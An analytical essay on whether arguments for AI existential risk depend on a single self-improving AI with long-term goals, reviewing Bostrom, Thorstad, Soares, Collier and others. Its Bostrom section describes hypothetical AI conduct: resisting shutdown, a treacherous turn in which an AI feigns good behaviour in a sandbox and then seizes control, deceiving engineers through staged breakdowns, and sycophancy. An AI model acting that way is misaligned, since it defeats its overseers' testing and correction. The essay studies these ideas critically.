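# Do AI safety concerns depend on a self-improving AI with a long-term goal?

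## The assumption and what it would mean to need it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Part of the field deals with present-day systems such as chatbots. Another part deals with possible future systems, including general AI (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work humans can do, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual fields. Some researchers think a superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans, which they call existential risk.

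In the best-known story of how that might happen, a single machine improves itself, gets better at improving itself, and soon becomes far more capable than its makers. It also has a goal that reaches decades or centuries ahead, and people are an obstacle to it. Critics point out that nobody has shown that general AI would look like this, and they conclude that the worry has no foundation. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, has remarked that the assumption often goes unstated, which makes it hard to tell how many of the arguments for concern depend on it.

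### The critique

El Louadi (2025) makes this critique bluntly in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that both depend on an intelligence explosion producing a superintelligence that turns out to have lethal aims. He calls the explosion the "foundational premise" of the thesis and finds "exactly zero instances" of it in sixty years.

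The premise goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965). Good, a British mathematician, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He welcomed the prospect, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

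El Louadi offers several kinds of evidence that nothing of the sort has happened. In self-improvement experiments, he says, systems improve a little over one or two cycles and then level off. Human researchers conceived every major architectural advance of 2023 to 2025. Performance has risen smoothly with computing power over more than a millionfold range, without the upward bend that would suggest AI was speeding up its own progress. He adds that yearly research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

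That last comparison is weak, because no model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU and gains must shrink as models near the top. The smooth curve is better evidence, though it is not obvious what it is evidence against. Good's explosion starts only once a machine outdoes humans at all intellectual work, design included. No such machine existed in 2025, so Good too would have expected no explosion by then. The curve tells more heavily against a different claim, that AI was already accelerating its own development, and El Louadi himself grants that data through 2025 do not rule out later acceleration. (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judge that the feedback from AI into AI research cannot yet sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.)

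Critics target different premises. The philosopher David Thorstad reports that an expert panel had singled out the explosion hypothesis for criticism, much as El Louadi does. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask a more basic question, whether AI will transform society at all. They find that confident forecasts depend on beliefs about history and technological change that technical expertise cannot settle, so the forecasters carry a heavy burden of argument. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven on three counts: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Only the last of these has much to do with self-improvement. Because "unproven" can refer to such different claims, the assumption has to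 be broken into separate claims before anyone can test it.

### Four parts

The picture of one self-improving AI with a long-term goal combines four separate claims.

| Part | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| One unified agent | All the actions come from a single decision-maker | A chess player moves all the white pieces; nobody moves all the cars in a city |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI helps make better AI, which is in turn better at making AI | A workshop uses its lathe to cut parts for a more exact lathe, then uses that one to make a lathe more exact still |
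| Goal-directedness | The system chooses actions because it expects them to bring about a certain outcome, in new situations as well as familiar ones | A commuter finds the bus cancelled and borrows a bicycle |
| Long-term goal | The outcome lies well beyond the present task | A couple plants oaks for their grandchildren to sit under |

Centralized decision-making, goal-directedness, long-term goals and self-improvement do not have to occur together. A single computer can run every traffic light in a city on a fixed timetable without having a goal or improving itself. A search party looking for a lost child is goal-directed, since the searchers adapt to whatever they find, but it can manage without a leader and has no long-term goal, because it disbands once the child is safe. A programming assistant that only completes lines of code can help engineers build its successor, which completes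 code better and helps more with the next one. This process is recursive self-improvement, although no machine in it pursues a goal.

The long-term goal is the least independent of the four. A charity may protect a forest for centuries without a single mind directing it and without improving itself, but it does have to act on its aim. A long-term aim that is never acted on is harmless, so any AI whose long-term goal could worry someone is also goal-directed. But a goal-directed AI may have a goal that ends with its task, even if the task is long. For example, an AI might work for a week on a piece of software and have no goal concerning anything that happens after delivery.

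In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly than the common picture of one program editing its own code. The term covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. It also applies whether an AI builds a new system or alters its own files. The thing that improves can therefore be a whole laboratory, including its researchers, its code-writing models and the tests it uses to decide what to keep. Under this broader definition, El Louadi's observation that humans designed every major architecture rules out only the autonomous version.

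Nor does recursive self-improvement have to explode. A common model, which Ord sets out, makes the rate at which capability *A* grows proportional to a power of *A*:

dA/dt = kAʳ

If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. The feedback exists whenever *r* is positive, so observing it doesn't tell us which kind of growth will follow. Cunningham and colleagues use this sort of model to dispute Good's claim that a machine that can design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. It need not do so if good ideas get harder to find, or if some other input, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.

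Superintelligence could also arrive without recursive improvement. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes four routes from general AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, a new kind of AI method, large collectives of interacting AIs, and recursive improvement. The route through collectives doesn't require a unified agent either, at least at first.

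### Misalignment and instrumental convergence

Misalignment means that an AI's behaviour or aims differ from what its developers or users intend. A chatbot that flatters a user with a false answer is therefore misaligned in its behaviour, whether or not it has any aim. El Louadi finds such flattery reassuring because it looks like excessive deference rather than a bid for power. He may be right, but it is still misalignment. His table of risks lists misaligned superintelligence as speculative, while his text places today's alignment difficulties among the observable risks. So by his own classification, some concern about misalignment does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He denies that misalignment will become lethal, arguing that catastrophic failure rates have fallen by orders of magnitude, but he gives no figures.

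Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win a yacht race both need money and need to stay alive. If the same holds for machines, an AI could resist shutdown without any wish to live, because it cannot finish its work once switched off. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) qualify the claim. They write that resources and continued operation could become useful to an AI, depending on the system and its constraints, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. One such condition is the time span of the goal, since a route planner that finishes in two seconds gains nothing from being switched on tomorrow.

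*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counts self-improvement among the sub-goals of almost any general AI. An AI with a long-term goal would have a reason to make itself more capable, which helps explain why the older literature so often presents the four parts together. But improvement does not imply a long-term goal, since a laboratory can improve its models for years without giving any of them one.

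### Needed for which conclusion?

Someone can hold that AI deserves serious concern while thinking catastrophe improbable, just as a driver fastens a seat belt without expecting to crash. The claim that catastrophe is likely is stronger, and the claim that there will be little time and only one attempt to get things right is different again. An argument might have to assume recursive self-improvement to show that time will be short, but not to show that the danger deserves attention. Critics and defenders who do not say which conclusion they mean can argue at length without actually disagreeing.

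In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier counts herself among the people who worry about superintelligent AI. But she complains that the book's case needs a discontinuity, a jump in capability far above the previous trend, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for one. Without it, she says, it is hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail, because people could practise on weaker systems first. She does not take this as a reason to stop worrying. She says many researchers expect no uncontrollable explosion in capability but still think AI systems have a real chance of taking over the world.

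Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED abbreviates the book's title) that the core of the case survives without an intelligence explosion. He notes that the AIs in the book's own takeover story cannot improve themselves much until humanity has already lost control, and that the book leaves open whether there will be one superintelligence or many. He compares the single attempt to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth, where engineers may know a great deal about spacecraft but still get only one try because a miss kills everybody. In a comment on his reply, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording but maintained that the book's scenario requires a radical break between the first general AI and earlier systems.

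Harms and Collier are partly answering different questions. The asteroid analogy shows that a failure could be final, which requires only that an AI be misaligned and strong enough to win, however it became that strong. The analogy does not show that earlier practice will be of little use. Harms agrees that practice would help, though he doubts that weaker systems can stand in for one able to take over the world. If practice helps a lot, having only one attempt is much less frightening, and the claim that doom is nearly certain is hard to defend. Collier seems to have the stronger argument on that narrower point.

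"Little time" comes closest to needing recursive self-improvement. Ord expects it to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond. He also thinks that bigger jumps between one model and the next would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. But other kinds of rapid progress would also shorten the time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware, growing investment and more efficient algorithms multiply the effective computing power behind AI about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down). These factors come from past trends and don't assume an intelligence explosion. How much capability each tenfold increase will add is uncertain, so fast progress without an explosion is possible but not established.

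### How the test works

An unproven premise weakens only the arguments that use it. Suppose one argument for concern relies on an intelligence explosion and another on criminals using AI to attack hospitals. Doubt about the explosion does not weaken the argument about criminals. One sound argument that doesn't use the assumption is enough to refute the claim that there is no case for concern without it. But an argument that omits the explosion still needs true premises and valid steps to be sound.

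*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes the reply that forms of AI other than a runaway one may also pose a global risk. For this to be an argument, someone still has to say which forms and how they would do the damage.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports that several writers think the arguments for catastrophic risk describe many separate paths, and that people misread them as one story in which every step must come true. A story with five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and it fails if a critic refutes any step. If there are instead three independent paths, each with a probability of 5 per cent, the probability that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Ruling out one path lowers this to about 10 per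 cent.

Separate dangers add up, but defenders can misuse this by treating several weak arguments as a strong one. If nobody has a good reason for the 5 per cent, listing three such paths instead of one doesn't supply a reason, and paths that share a doubtful premise are not independent. Even within a single path, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. A real accident with an AI system may show that safeguards fail without showing whether such failures could end in extinction.

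The eight cases below include arguments, design proposals, a real incident and a measured trend. For each, we identify which of the four parts it uses and how much and what kind of concern remains without those parts.

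## Bostrom's argument for a takeover by one superintelligence

Among arguments for concern about AI, Nick Bostrom's comes closest to the picture that critics attack, because it uses all four parts of the assumption. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In the book, he asks whether people could build a seed AI in a way that lets humanity survive the intelligence explosion that follows. A seed AI is one designed from the start to understand and rewrite itself. He concludes that one machine will probably take over the world and use it for something people don't value, unless somebody first works out how to give the machine the right goals.

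### Seed AI and the "basic AI drives"

The idea of a seed AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about it in the early 2000s. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later described the reasoning behind it in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They recall that no method of building AI worked very well in 2003, so it was reasonable to guess that researchers would stay stuck until they understood intelligence. Someone who did understand it could write a small, clean program that would do the hard work of improving itself.

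Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems with goals would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. This is an early statement of instrumental convergence. He wrote that without careful design, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would break into other computers to copy itself.

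The robot behaves this way only if its goal is open-ended, such as winning as many chess games as it can. Omohundro's robot improves itself because a better player wins more games, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI does so because its designers built it to.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated these matters on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2011 they argued in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion.) Yudkowsky pictured a small team whose new insights let it build "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed, which then reprogrammed itself. According to the reference entry *Recursive self-improvement*, Hanson expected many improvements to accumulate slowly, without a sharp change.

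Hanson doubted that one project could use AI to make better AI so much faster than everyone else that the rest of the world stopped mattering. He did not deny that AI would help with this work, but he asked why other tools that help people make tools had not led to runaway improvement. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who had planned a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. Bostrom's book was closer to Yudkowsky's view.

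### The argument in seven premises

Bostrom develops his case over several chapters. It comes to roughly this:

| | Premise | Parts of the assumption it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will build a machine with about the general ability of a human | None |
| 2 | The machine will soon become superintelligent, because it does more and more of the work of improving itself | Recursive self-improvement |
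| 3 | The leading project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition | None directly, but it relies on the speed in premise 2 |
| 4 | The machine will use that lead to become the world's only top-level decision-maker | One unified agent, goal-directedness, long-term goal |
| 5 | A very intelligent machine can have almost any final goal, and it will probably have one that doesn't suit people | Goal-directedness |
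| 6 | Almost any final goal gives the machine reason to protect itself and to gather resources, including those people need to live | Goal-directedness, long-term goal |
| 7 | Tests will not expose the danger, because a machine with such a goal would behave well until it was strong enough to win | Goal-directedness, long-term goal |

The conclusion is that existential catastrophe is the likely outcome unless people solve the problem of goals in advance.

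Most of the table still holds without self-improvement, but the decisive strategic advantage then needs another explanation. Removing the long-term goal weakens the argument more, because a machine whose only goal is to complete its present task has no reason to take over the world, hoard resources for later, or wait years for its chance.

The AI's unity would also help it take over. Members of human organizations quarrel and leak secrets. In the book's chapter on strategic advantage, Bostrom observes that the modules of an AI need not have preferences of their own, so rivals would have no disgruntled members to bribe. He thinks this would make it easier for an AI to pursue secret plans over a long period. If there were instead many systems with different aims, some of them might reveal the others' plans.

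Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A highly intelligent machine could, for example, have calculating digits of pi as its only goal. The thesis shows that such a machine is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom argues that it is likely because what people value is hard to specify. Nobody knows how to define a good life in code, whereas a programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines.

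### How fast would the machine improve?

In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, the chapter on the speed of the takeoff, Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O/R

Here *I* is the machine's intelligence. *O* is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and *R* is recalcitrance, the machine's resistance to improvement. Similarly, a student who works hard at an easy subject learns quickly.

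The effort to make the machine more intelligent comes from the machine, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first the machine contributes almost nothing. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which it contributes more than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in the machine's intelligence also increases the effort going into the next improvement.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that the equation is true by definition. It predicts nothing until someone says how effort and recalcitrance change. Suppose that the machine supplies all the effort and that its effort equals its intelligence, so that *O* = *I*. If recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*, then

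dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = I₀eᵗᐟᵏ

where *I₀* is the starting intelligence. This is exponential growth, with a doubling every 0.69*k*. Now suppose instead that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = *kI*. The intelligence cancels out:

dI/dt = I/(kI) = 1/k, which gives I = I₀ + t/k

Growth is now only linear. The machine does get better at improving itself, but the work gets harder at exactly the same rate. With a starting intelligence of 1, *k* equal to 1 and time in years, the assumptions lead to very different results:

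| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Kind of growth | Intelligence after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Linear | 6 |
| Stays constant | Exponential | About 148 |
| Falls in inverse proportion | Faster than exponential | Already infinite on paper after one year |

Bostrom works out the exponential case and a version of the last one. He imagines a machine that becomes easier to improve as it grows more capable, so its capability doubles every 18 months while outsiders do the work. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold shortly before the 18th month, when the equation reaches infinity. Bostrom says that physical limits, if nothing else, would stop a real machine from getting there. He offers both cases only as illustrations and admits that nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves around the human level. He thinks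 a takeoff lasting from minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades, though he doesn't rule out the slower one.

The three rows correspond to *r* = 0, 1 and 2 in Ord's version of the model, in which the growth rate is proportional to capability raised to the power *r*. Ord finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also stresses the time each loop takes, from one improvement to the next.

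Even linear growth could be fast. If *k* were one day instead of one year, the machine would be a hundred times as intelligent after 99 days. So an argument that self-improvement won't be exponential doesn't by itself show that people will have plenty of time. The equation also doesn't include a unit of intelligence, and "a hundred times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. We can use the equation to see what Bostrom has to assume, but not to determine whether he is right.

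He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Researchers may have everything in place except one insight. A machine that has just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but much faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. If the program ran on an ordinary computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power.

The reading example has become much less convincing. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine able to read that fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. That is roughly what happened. Companies trained language models on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could match people at most work, and they bought enormous amounts of hardware along the way. Both steps produced real gains, but the gains came over years and developers can't repeat them.

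That leaves growing effort to carry most of the case for a fast takeoff. *Superintelligence 6* finds the weakest step just before the crossover, where Bostrom needs either explosive progress already or a crossover close at hand. It illustrates the difficulty with Google. If employees spend half a per cent of their day on searches, a search engine that is 10 per cent faster saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. Google would approach the crossover only if its products helped with nearly everything its staff did. An AI that can do research helps with far more than a search engine, so the crossover is easier to imagine for AI, but Bostrom gives no estimate of where it lies. (Thorstad has since argued that improvement will get harder as the easy ideas run out, which in Bostrom's terms means rising recalcitrance.)

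### From a fast takeoff to a takeover

The speed of the takeoff determines how far ahead the leading project gets. Bostrom finds that in six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, the nearest rival trailed the leader by one to 60 months. If the takeoff lasts a week, even a rival one month behind is too late. If it lasts thirty years, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will be able to dictate to the rest.

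A takeoff of intermediate length may or may not let one project take over. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later. The leader, still six months ahead, reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, when the rival's machine still depends on human engineers. The rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15, so the leader may have three months to disable it even though the two takeoffs overlap.

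A government that controlled the leading machine could use its lead to dominate the world, which would be a different kind of disaster. For the machine itself to take over, its goals must conflict with those of its makers, and they must fail to notice the conflict.

Bostrom explains that failure with what he calls the treacherous turn. In his story, driverless trucks and military drones cause accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A team then tests a seed AI in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and it behaves better and better. When the team lets it out, it begins to reshape the world according to its own goal. It had behaved well in the sandbox because good behaviour was useful while it was weak.

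Bostrom warns against reading this too narrowly. An AI might accept being switched off if it expected its programmers to give its successor a similar goal. It might deliberately break down in a way that reassured the engineers and led them to trust the next system too much. The AI also doesn't need a secret plan from the beginning. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it does so with good answers and a pleasant manner. Later it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which serves the goal more reliably. Its goal hasn't changed, and it needs to hide the new idea only until nobody can stop it.

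In Bostrom's takeover scenario, as *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it, the AI carries out its plan openly once it no longer needs secrecy, perhaps killing the humans at the start to remove opposition.

The sponsor example is more persuasive because it doesn't require the AI to be especially patient, and people are familiar with rules that work until somebody finds a loophole. But a loophole leads to a world takeover only if the AI is already very powerful when it finds the loophole, or can hide it until it becomes powerful. If AIs improve slowly, some will find loopholes while they are weak, and people will see the results.

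### Adamczewski on what the argument needs

Tom Adamczewski, who did the work while at Bostrom's institute, asked how much of the argument depends on a sudden jump. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, finds that Bostrom combines a focus on alignment (giving AI the right goals), the assumption of a discontinuity in capability, and the conclusion that existential catastrophe is likely. The discontinuity supports three separate steps:

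- A single AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far ahead of every other AI, which is unlikely when everyone improves gradually.
- Trial and error fails if the first AI with the wrong goals is already too strong to correct. With gradual progress, people could learn from weaker ones.
- The treacherous turn must come as a surprise. Without a jump, people would probably see less capable AIs try to deceive them and fail.

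Adamczewski concludes that Bostrom's case for a likely catastrophe depends on the discontinuity. He then describes newer arguments that don't depend on it. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still think the danger comes from misalignment, but they think human values could gradually lose influence as misaligned AIs spread through the economy. They seem undecided whether to call this an existential risk. Other people worry that someone will misuse AI, that AI will make war between great powers more likely, or that competition will erode what people value. These dangers don't depend on misalignment or a discontinuity, and they are rarely existential in scale.

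Adamczewski also found that people had generally made the newer arguments in less detail than the old ones, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person. He asked people to say which one did, because the answer affects how strong the case is, what work to do first, and whether outsiders who reject one argument disagree with the others.

His reading of Bostrom is mostly right, but in Bostrom's example of the two projects, the leader gains its advantage through steady acceleration over a year, without any single leap. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, and offers this distinction as a partial answer to the claim that the arguments have shifted. The distinction matters less for safety than one might expect, because people who need two years to understand and repair a fault will fail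 if the machine becomes superintelligent in one, even if its progress is continuous. Bostrom's argument therefore requires progress to be too fast for people to respond, and a discontinuity is only one way for that to happen.

A reader raised a difficulty with gradual progress in a summary of Adamczewski's post. People may notice a misaligned system early but not know how to fix it, and they may keep using it because it is aligned well enough to be useful. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents in which governments disagree about the remedy, some countries ban the research and others speed it up. This could happen without a treacherous turn, but only if people kept failing after many warnings, and nobody in the discussion gave a strong reason to expect that.

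### Did advocates change the argument and keep the conclusion?

Given Adamczewski's findings, a critic could complain that advocates settled on their conclusion first and then looked for reasons to support it. They first said that AI deserved priority because of a sudden jump, and when fewer people believed in the jump, they found other reasons for the same priority.

The complaint is partly justified. In 2019 the replacement arguments were scattered over a few blog posts, and people who had been confident because of Bostrom's argument should have become less confident when they gave up one of its main premises. The conclusion may still be right, but confidence in it should now depend on the strength of the new arguments.

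But the conclusion changed. Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe was likely, and the newer arguments mostly claim less. The view that AI safety deserves serious work survived, and it is much easier to support. Some of the people changed too. One of Adamczewski's readers pointed out that some people surely worried about misuse in 2010, and that the difference may be that the AI safety community had since let them in. The ideas do not divide neatly into old and new, since an early worry about whether an AI's values would survive self-modification never required sudden growth.

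Some people may not have changed their argument. Another reader had the impression that many who prepare for a discontinuity think it unlikely. If someone thinks a discontinuity has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and a 50 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe if it does, it adds 10 percentage points to their estimate of the risk. That is plenty to worry about if they have some basis for the numbers.

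In 2019 it was fair to criticize the lack of detail, but that criticism is weaker now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since published a premise-by-premise argument that AI agents may seek power. Whether or not it is sound, his argument does not rely on an intelligence explosion.

### Soares's defence

Soares and Bensinger answer a related criticism, that Soares's institute spent years on recursive self-improvement because it misunderstood how general AI would arrive. They reply that the critics have forgotten whom the institute was arguing with. Around 2008, most people ignored the subject or thought AI could never surpass humans by much. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing at its historical rate even after AI joined the research. Hanson thought humanity's power came from its culture, which no single machine could outstrip.

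The idea of self-improvement answered people who doubted that AI could surpass its makers, since a machine that can improve itself need not stop at their level. On this account, the important conclusion was that AI could rapidly become far more capable than humans, and the self-improving "seed AI" was only one way to argue for it.

Soares adds that the first general AI might be dangerous before it improves itself. If its workings are complex and messy, inventing a technology that kills everyone may be easier for it than understanding its own mind. He says the main change in his outlook over the preceding decade was coming to think that researchers might stumble into a powerful AI that nobody, including the AI, understands well enough to rewrite. He also concedes that his colleagues were slow to see how far deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, would go.

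A reader objected that this history left out a plan by Soares's organization, then called the Singularity Institute, to build a seed AI. Around 2006 its website asked for money to start a long-term project to create a recursively self-improving AI, so the idea was more than a debating point. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky jokingly called the organization the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

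The reader is right about the history. Soares says that a seed AI was once Yudkowsky's top guess, but he plays down how central it was to the organization's plans. This error does not refute his argument, because an institute can be wrong about which machine to build and still be right that machines will surpass people. But it makes it harder to treat the emphasis on self-improvement as just a cautious way of arguing.

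Soares's evidence is also limited. He cites AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that taught itself to play board games such as Go and far surpassed human players without rewriting its own code. *The Problem*, an essay that argues AI is extremely dangerous, similarly maintains that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. That is plausible, and machines already exceed people at many tasks. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program could serve as its own perfect practice opponent. Scientific research has none of these features, so AlphaZero is weak evidence of how quickly a general AI would surpass people at research.

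In a discussion with readers, Soares admitted that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused the point at which an AI can improve itself with other critical points. His main reason to expect a jump was now human evolution. Natural selection carried our ancestors past some threshold that chimpanzees never crossed, and human ability then grew rapidly without anyone redesigning the brain. Something similar could happen to AI. Christiano objected that AI seemed to be improving at programming at about the same pace as at other work, and he saw no sign of such a threshold. One evolutionary precedent is weak evidence for a jump in a technology that people develop in a completely different way. But because Soares relies on that precedent, his expectation of a jump does not depend on self-improvement.

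### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also separates a takeover from self-improvement. As Harms noted, the AIs in its takeover story improve themselves mainly after humanity has lost control. Without that improvement they might remain weaker, but humanity would still have lost. El Louadi's objection that the book depends on an intelligence explosion therefore applies better to *Superintelligence* than to the book he was criticizing.

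Collier's objection about discontinuity is stronger, and *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reports that several reviewers raised it. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that alignment would fail even with gradual progress. The post's question is what justifies this claim if there is no intelligence explosion.

One possible answer is that there must be a first AI able to defeat humanity, even if it is only slightly stronger than the one before. An AI that wanted to take over could make its treacherous turn at that point, so the good behaviour of earlier systems would be poor evidence of how this one would behave. This answer doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or self-improvement, but it makes the argument depend much more on the AI's goals. The AI must have an aim that reaches beyond its present task, must recognize when it can win, and must have hidden that aim in every weaker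 version from people who were looking for it.

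## Two objections to self-improvement, from Thorstad and Salib

Bostrom's fast takeoff happens only if each improvement to an AI brings the next one sooner and people or AIs keep making improvements. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the improvements would keep coming faster. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that a capable AI would choose to improve itself at all. The objections are independent, because Salib is willing to assume that self-improvement is technically easy, and Thorstad's reasons apply no matter who makes the improvements.

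### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) states Good's idea of an intelligence explosion more precisely. On this hypothesis, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate until machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's future. Thorstad accepts much that other sceptics dispute, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he argues against the claim that their intelligence would grow in this way.

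The growth has to be enormous, because some advocates have in mind a machine a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as a human. David Chalmers, a philosopher who defended the hypothesis in 2010, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Ordinary exponential growth may not reach such levels quickly. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which speeds up so much that it reaches infinity on a fixed date, as in Bostrom's 18-month example.

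Growth of that kind can stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Defenders therefore have to show that AI will keep improving quickly through many doublings, not just that it is doing so now. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

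One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish near the surface are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years (Moore's law), but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks machines that took over the research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

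Bottlenecks could also hold improvement back. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times as fast. The physical work behind AI, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power, limits progress in the same way. But a laboratory working ten times as fast would still do a decade's work in a year, so a bottleneck could prevent an intelligence explosion and still leave people very little time to respond.

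Physics and cost also limit growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Growth therefore has to end somewhere, though not necessarily near the human level.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. If that holds in general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

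The result depends on the units, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has about ten-to-one odds of winning, and an 800-point lead raises them to a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and nobody can say whether intelligence grows with the rating or with the odds. Thorstad says that no plausible measure that grows exponentially has appeared, and he invites defenders to propose one. That is fair to ask of people who predict an intelligence explosion. But given the problem with units, we can infer little from his linear trends about how fast an AI's ability to do research would grow.

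### The evidence from Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad quotes Good as the source of the hypothesis but doesn't rebut him separately. Thorstad's reasons for expecting slower growth also count against Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Thorstad spends more time on Chalmers and Bostrom, who offered evidence for the hypothesis.

Chalmers relies on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could design another at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. As evidence, he cites Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. He suggests that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing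 of importance.

Thorstad finds two faults in the Turing example. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his success is poor evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, Turing's gift was for design. Some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent and couldn't have done the same work, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with the ability to design machines. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no support.

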